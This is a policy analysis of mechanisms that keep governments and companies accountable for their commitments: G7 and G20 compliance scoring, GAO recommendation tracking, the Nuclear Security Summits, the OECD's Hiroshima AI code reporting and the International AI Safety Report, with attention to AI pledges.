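Most AI commitments are not written into law, so a government can drop one without a vote. A commitment can still last if somebody keeps asking what became of it, but nobody had that job for the company pledges of 2023. In other fields, people have followed up on commitments for decades, and some have measured the results.

### Grading the promises of summits

The G7, a group of seven large democracies plus the European Union, makes long lists of promises at its yearly summit. Since 1996, volunteer students and scholars at the University of Toronto have published a yearly report on whether the members kept those promises. No government pays for the reports.

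Analysts first list every commitment in the summit's documents, counting only collective promises of future action that are precise enough to measure. They then pick a sample that reflects the summit's main themes and search public sources for what each member did before the next summit. Full compliance earns +1, partial compliance or work in progress earns 0, and inaction or contrary action earns −1. Under the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), a member also gets −1 if analysts find no evidence either way. The group averages the scores and converts them to percentages, so a 0 becomes 50%.

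Because of that conversion, governments can average 80% by fully keeping 60% of their promises and making a start on the rest. The percentages are therefore easy to misread as the share of promises kept.

The 2025 G7 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, scored 80% for compliance. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) based that score on 20 of the summit's 148 commitments. The 2023 and 2024 summits scored 96% and 92%, and the average for all G7 summits is 78%. A sister project has scored the G20 since 2008. *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton, 2026) reports an average of 71% over 447 assessments.

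G7 members comply with their AI commitments more than with most of their others. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) gives an average compliance of 92% for the four AI commitments that analysts had assessed by then. Adding one from the *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (G7 Research Group, 2025) and two from the Kananaskis summit brings the average to about 91% across seven commitments.

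| Summit | What the leaders promised on AI | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | Promote training for new jobs and for workers at risk of being left out | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | Explore ways to share research results and bring AI initiatives together | 100% |
| Cornwall, 2021 | Aim to rally partners around an open, human-centred approach | 94% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | Have ministers set up talks on generative AI by the end of the year | 100% |
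| Apulia, 2024 | Work to ensure that AI fosters inclusion and equal opportunities at work | 94% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Keep investing in programmes that help small firms adopt AI | 88% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Use AI to build secure and affordable energy systems | 88% |

None of these promises requires anyone to test a model, so the high average is weak evidence of safety. The leaders' interests have also shifted away from risks. By Kirton's count, 21 of the 24 AI commitments in 2018 dealt with risks, compared with eight of the 47 in the 2025 statement on AI.

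Some promises are also very hard to break. At the New Delhi summit in 2023, G20 leaders promised to promote international cooperation on AI and further discussions on governing it. *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave all 20 members full marks. Argentina's credits included a seminar on web accessibility and AI, and a United Nations resolution that the General Assembly adopted by consensus. Under the scoring rules, even a public statement can count as action. By contrast, the G20 Research Group found that compliance with a promise on the transparency of digital platforms, made in Rio de Janeiro a year later, was 55% at the halfway point.

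### Wording and follow-up

In *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, Kirton and Rapson looked for features of promises that go with higher compliance scores. They used 5,407 scores, each for one member on one promise, covering 277 G20 promises from 2008 to 2018. Promises with strong verbs such as "pledge" scored about 12 points higher than those with weak ones such as "support". Promises on a subject that ministers also met to discuss scored about 4 points higher, but promises with a specific date scored about 15 points lower.

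Together, the features Kirton and Rapson tested explain only about 7% of the variation, and they warn against assuming that any of them causes compliance. Leaders may choose strong verbs for things they already mean to do.

The result for dates is less discouraging than it looks, because a missed deadline is a visible failure, while analysts can count an undated promise as work in progress for years. Other data show little or no drop in compliance for promises with deadlines. The summit publication *G7 France* reports average compliance of 76% for G7 climate promises with deadlines, against 74% for all G7 climate promises. It also reports that compliance was 10% higher in years when environment ministers met.

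Promises that include their own system for monitoring progress may have the highest compliance. *G20 Compliance on Commitments by Catalyst Type* (Larionova, Rakhmangulov and Shelepov, 2018) gives them a score of about 82%, compared with about 69% for promises with a timeline, but the 82% is based on only four promises.

A summit host who wanted a high score could therefore leave out the dates and promise more discussions. The Toronto group publishes the wording beside the score, but it can do little else about this.

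### Auditors who come back

GAO tracks its recommendations for years after making them. Each recommendation names the person who should act. In April 2026, for example, GAO asked the secretary of defense to ensure that the under secretary for acquisition required officials to record lessons from AI purchases. GAO then lists the recommendation on its website as "open" until its staff confirm what the agency did or decide that the recommendation no longer applies.

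GAO usually measures the share of its recommendations that agencies carry out within four years, because few are carried out after that. Agencies and Congress typically implement more than 70% of all recommendations, according to GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan*. By January 2026, agencies had carried out 77% of the recommendations made five years earlier, Legis1 reports. GAO chooses what to recommend and is judged partly on how many recommendations are carried out, so it has some reason to ask for things that agencies can manage.

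Agencies have been slower to carry out GAO's AI recommendations. By July 2025, they had carried out four of the 35 from December 2023. At a steady pace towards 70% in four years, they would have carried out about ten. Three recommendations from June 2023 on how the military buys AI were still open in July 2026, according to GAO's *Information Management*.

Recommendations go unimplemented partly because some depend on others. GAO recommended that the Army write its own guidance on buying AI once the Defense Department had issued department-wide guidance, so a delay at the department also delayed the Army. Presidents also replaced the orders and memos that the recommendations referred to.

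Still, repeated audits can expose neglected duties that few people would otherwise notice. From 2021 to 2024, the Small Business Administration published no list of its AI uses, although the law required one from the end of 2022. It published its first list, of seven early-stage uses, in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

GAO has lasted because it does not depend on the people it audits. It works for Congress, which requested or required 96% of its audit work in 2025, and its head serves a fifteen-year term. But GAO can only recommend changes, and Congress itself had left 277 of its suggestions for legislation open in February 2026, according to GAO's *Recommendations for Congress*. GAO is also shrinking, from more than 3,500 staff in 2025 to about 3,200 under its 2027 budget request, which will probably mean fewer follow-up reviews.

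### Leaders who had to report back

President Barack Obama invited world leaders to Washington in 2010 to discuss how to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. He asked each to bring a "house gift", meaning a specific action their country would take. Further summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Leaders reported at each one what they had done since the last, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*.

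All 53 participating states made a pledge at no fewer than one summit. From 2012, groups of countries also made joint pledges, which diplomats called "gift baskets". There were 13 of these in 2012, 14 in 2014 and 21 in 2016. The summits also produced joint communiqués, but Kutchesfahani and Davenport (2018) regard these as more symbolic than substantive and credit the national pledges with most of the tangible progress.

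At the last Nuclear Security Summit, Obama said that states had made about 260 commitments and carried out three-quarters of them, according to a transcript published by the Obama administration (2016). The Arms Control Association and a partner group later counted more than 935. Kutchesfahani and Davenport describe these as commitments, but the Arms Control Association's press release, *New Report Assesses the Impact of the Nuclear Security Summits*, calls them actions. The difference matters because 935 promises would be a much smaller achievement than 935 completed steps. Only Obama's figure comes with a completion rate, and as host he had an obvious interest in reporting a high one.

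Some of the results don't depend on counting rules. More than a dozen countries had got rid of all their highly enriched uranium and plutonium. States agreed in 2005 to strengthen the main treaty on protecting nuclear material, and the stronger version took effect in May 2016, weeks after the last summit. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, noted in its *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* that many states had still not joined or fully implemented the treaties.

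Governments held no more nuclear security summits after the fourth, as Obama's term was ending. They had agreed five action plans for international organisations to continue the work. Diplomats still meet in a contact group, and the International Atomic Energy Agency holds conferences on nuclear security. But leaders no longer have to tell each other every two years whether they kept their promises. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's index of nuclear security found slower progress in 2020 and backsliding in 2023. The end of the summits may be only part of the reason, since relations with Russia also collapsed and the pandemic disrupted inspections.

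The AI summits borrowed the nuclear summits' format but left out its most useful part, reporting on earlier promises. Governments have named hosts through 2028, giving the series a future that the nuclear summits lacked. But each host sets its own agenda and the series has only an ad hoc secretariat, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. Nobody at Paris or New Delhi had to account for the risk thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul.

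### The Hiroshima reports

The G7's most concrete work on AI began in 2023, when members agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI under Japan's presidency. *The G7's Response to AI Governance* (Rapson, 2024) found that the code's language was weak and that its provisions on public reporting were among its most concrete parts. The next year, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a research and standards body for mostly rich countries, to find a way to monitor the code.

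The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries and launched it on 7 February 2025. Companies describe how they assess risks, secure their systems and govern themselves, and the OECD publishes their answers in full. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese companies including Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank had promised to take part in the first round, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. Nineteen organisations reported in that round, and 24 had reported by late 2025.

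That is a small number for a framework open to every developer and user of advanced AI. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's research centre, has noted that the answers are also hard to compare because companies write them as free text. The OECD does not certify participants, and it warns that taking part does not amount to complying with other rules.

The framework has nevertheless continued through the G7 presidencies of Japan, Italy, Canada and France, and through a change of president in the United States. In June 2026 the OECD launched a second version, which OECD (2026) describes as easier for small and medium-sized firms. Organisations that reported by 1 September 2026 will feature in the OECD's next review.

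Repeat reporting matters more than how many companies have joined. The OECD invites companies to update their answers every year but cannot require it. The rise from 19 to 24 shows that new organisations joined, but not whether any of the first 19 reported again. If the next review said how many did, and listed what each had changed, readers could start to see who had kept to the code.

### A report that outlived its summit

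Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit and a full one in January 2025, before the Paris summit. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each named an adviser (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

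The French and Indian hosts gave safety much less attention than the British had, but neither had to commission the International AI Safety Report again. Bengio's experts have full control over its content, so a host cannot soften its findings to suit the summit's theme. They also publish shorter updates between editions. When the report's team announced the November 2025 update, it noted that the number of AI companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled that year, but that nobody yet knew how well the frameworks worked.

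The report summarises the evidence on AI's abilities, dangers and safeguards. That is useful context for the Seoul promises, but the report does not assess whether governments or companies have kept them.

The report is also vulnerable because it relies on one government's budget. Britain's institute provides its secretariat, and the November update (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*) carries a report number from the science department that Burnham abolished in July 2026. The institute survived, so the report can too.

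### Paperwork and easy promises

A company can fill in every box on a form without making its models any less dangerous. This objection applies most to the Hiroshima reports, which rely on companies' own descriptions. Toronto's analysts are independent but see only public information. They don't need to show that a summit caused a government's actions, so a G7 member that was going to fund AI training for small firms anyway still gets full marks.

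GAO's method answers the objection better because its auditors can read contracts and interview officials, as they did for the 13 AI purchases. The nuclear summits sometimes did better still, because inspectors can confirm that a country has shipped out its last highly enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent for AI is a published test of a named model by someone other than its developer. The British institute still provides such tests, but the American office stopped in July 2026.

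Some evidence counts against the complaint about easy promises. The Global Governance Program's manual sorts promises by whether members undertook to do more than before. Of the 20 promises from Kananaskis, the 12 ambitious ones averaged 78% at the halfway point. The manual gives 35% for the other eight, but only after halving their scores as a penalty for low ambition. Without the penalty they averaged 70%, still slightly below the ambitious promises. If low-ambition promises were simply easier to keep, they should have scored higher.

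But the sorting depends mostly on verbs, and "promote" counts as ambitious, so a promise to promote investment in quantum technology qualifies. Every member got full marks for it. Including the halved scores lowers the summit's average at that point from 75% to 61%. The lower figure is probably fairer, though the size of the penalty is arbitrary.

### What the lasting mechanisms share

The mechanisms that have kept going have permanent staff, a due date for the next report, public results, and a named person or body that has to act or respond. The table shows how far each one has these features.

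| Mechanism | Permanent staff | Fixed date | Named owner | Public results | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 scoring | A university group, mostly volunteers | Before each summit | Each government, but no official | Yes | Running since 1996 |
| GAO tracking | A permanent agency | No deadline for each item; a count after about four years | A named official | Yes | Running, with fewer staff |
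| Nuclear Security Summits | None; the host organised each one | Every two years until 2016 | Each state, for its own pledge | Mostly | Ended in 2016 |
| Hiroshima reports | OECD staff | April 2025, then September 2026 | Each company | Yes, unchecked | Second round under way |
| International AI Safety Report | A secretariat in Britain | Before each summit | The chair | Yes | Two editions |

Five cases are too few to prove that these features keep a mechanism going. People also tend to remember the mechanisms that lasted, while many reporting schemes probably stopped after one round without anyone writing about them. Still, the nuclear summits, the one case that ended, support the pattern. They had owners, dates, mostly public results and probably the best record of getting governments to act, but they had no permanent staff to call the next meeting once the president who had started them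 was leaving office.

The Climate Change Committee has a named owner, deadlines, permanent staff and public results, and it is also backed by statute. The September 2026 accord has a named owner in each company's board committee and now has its first deadlines, but it lacks permanent staff and public results.
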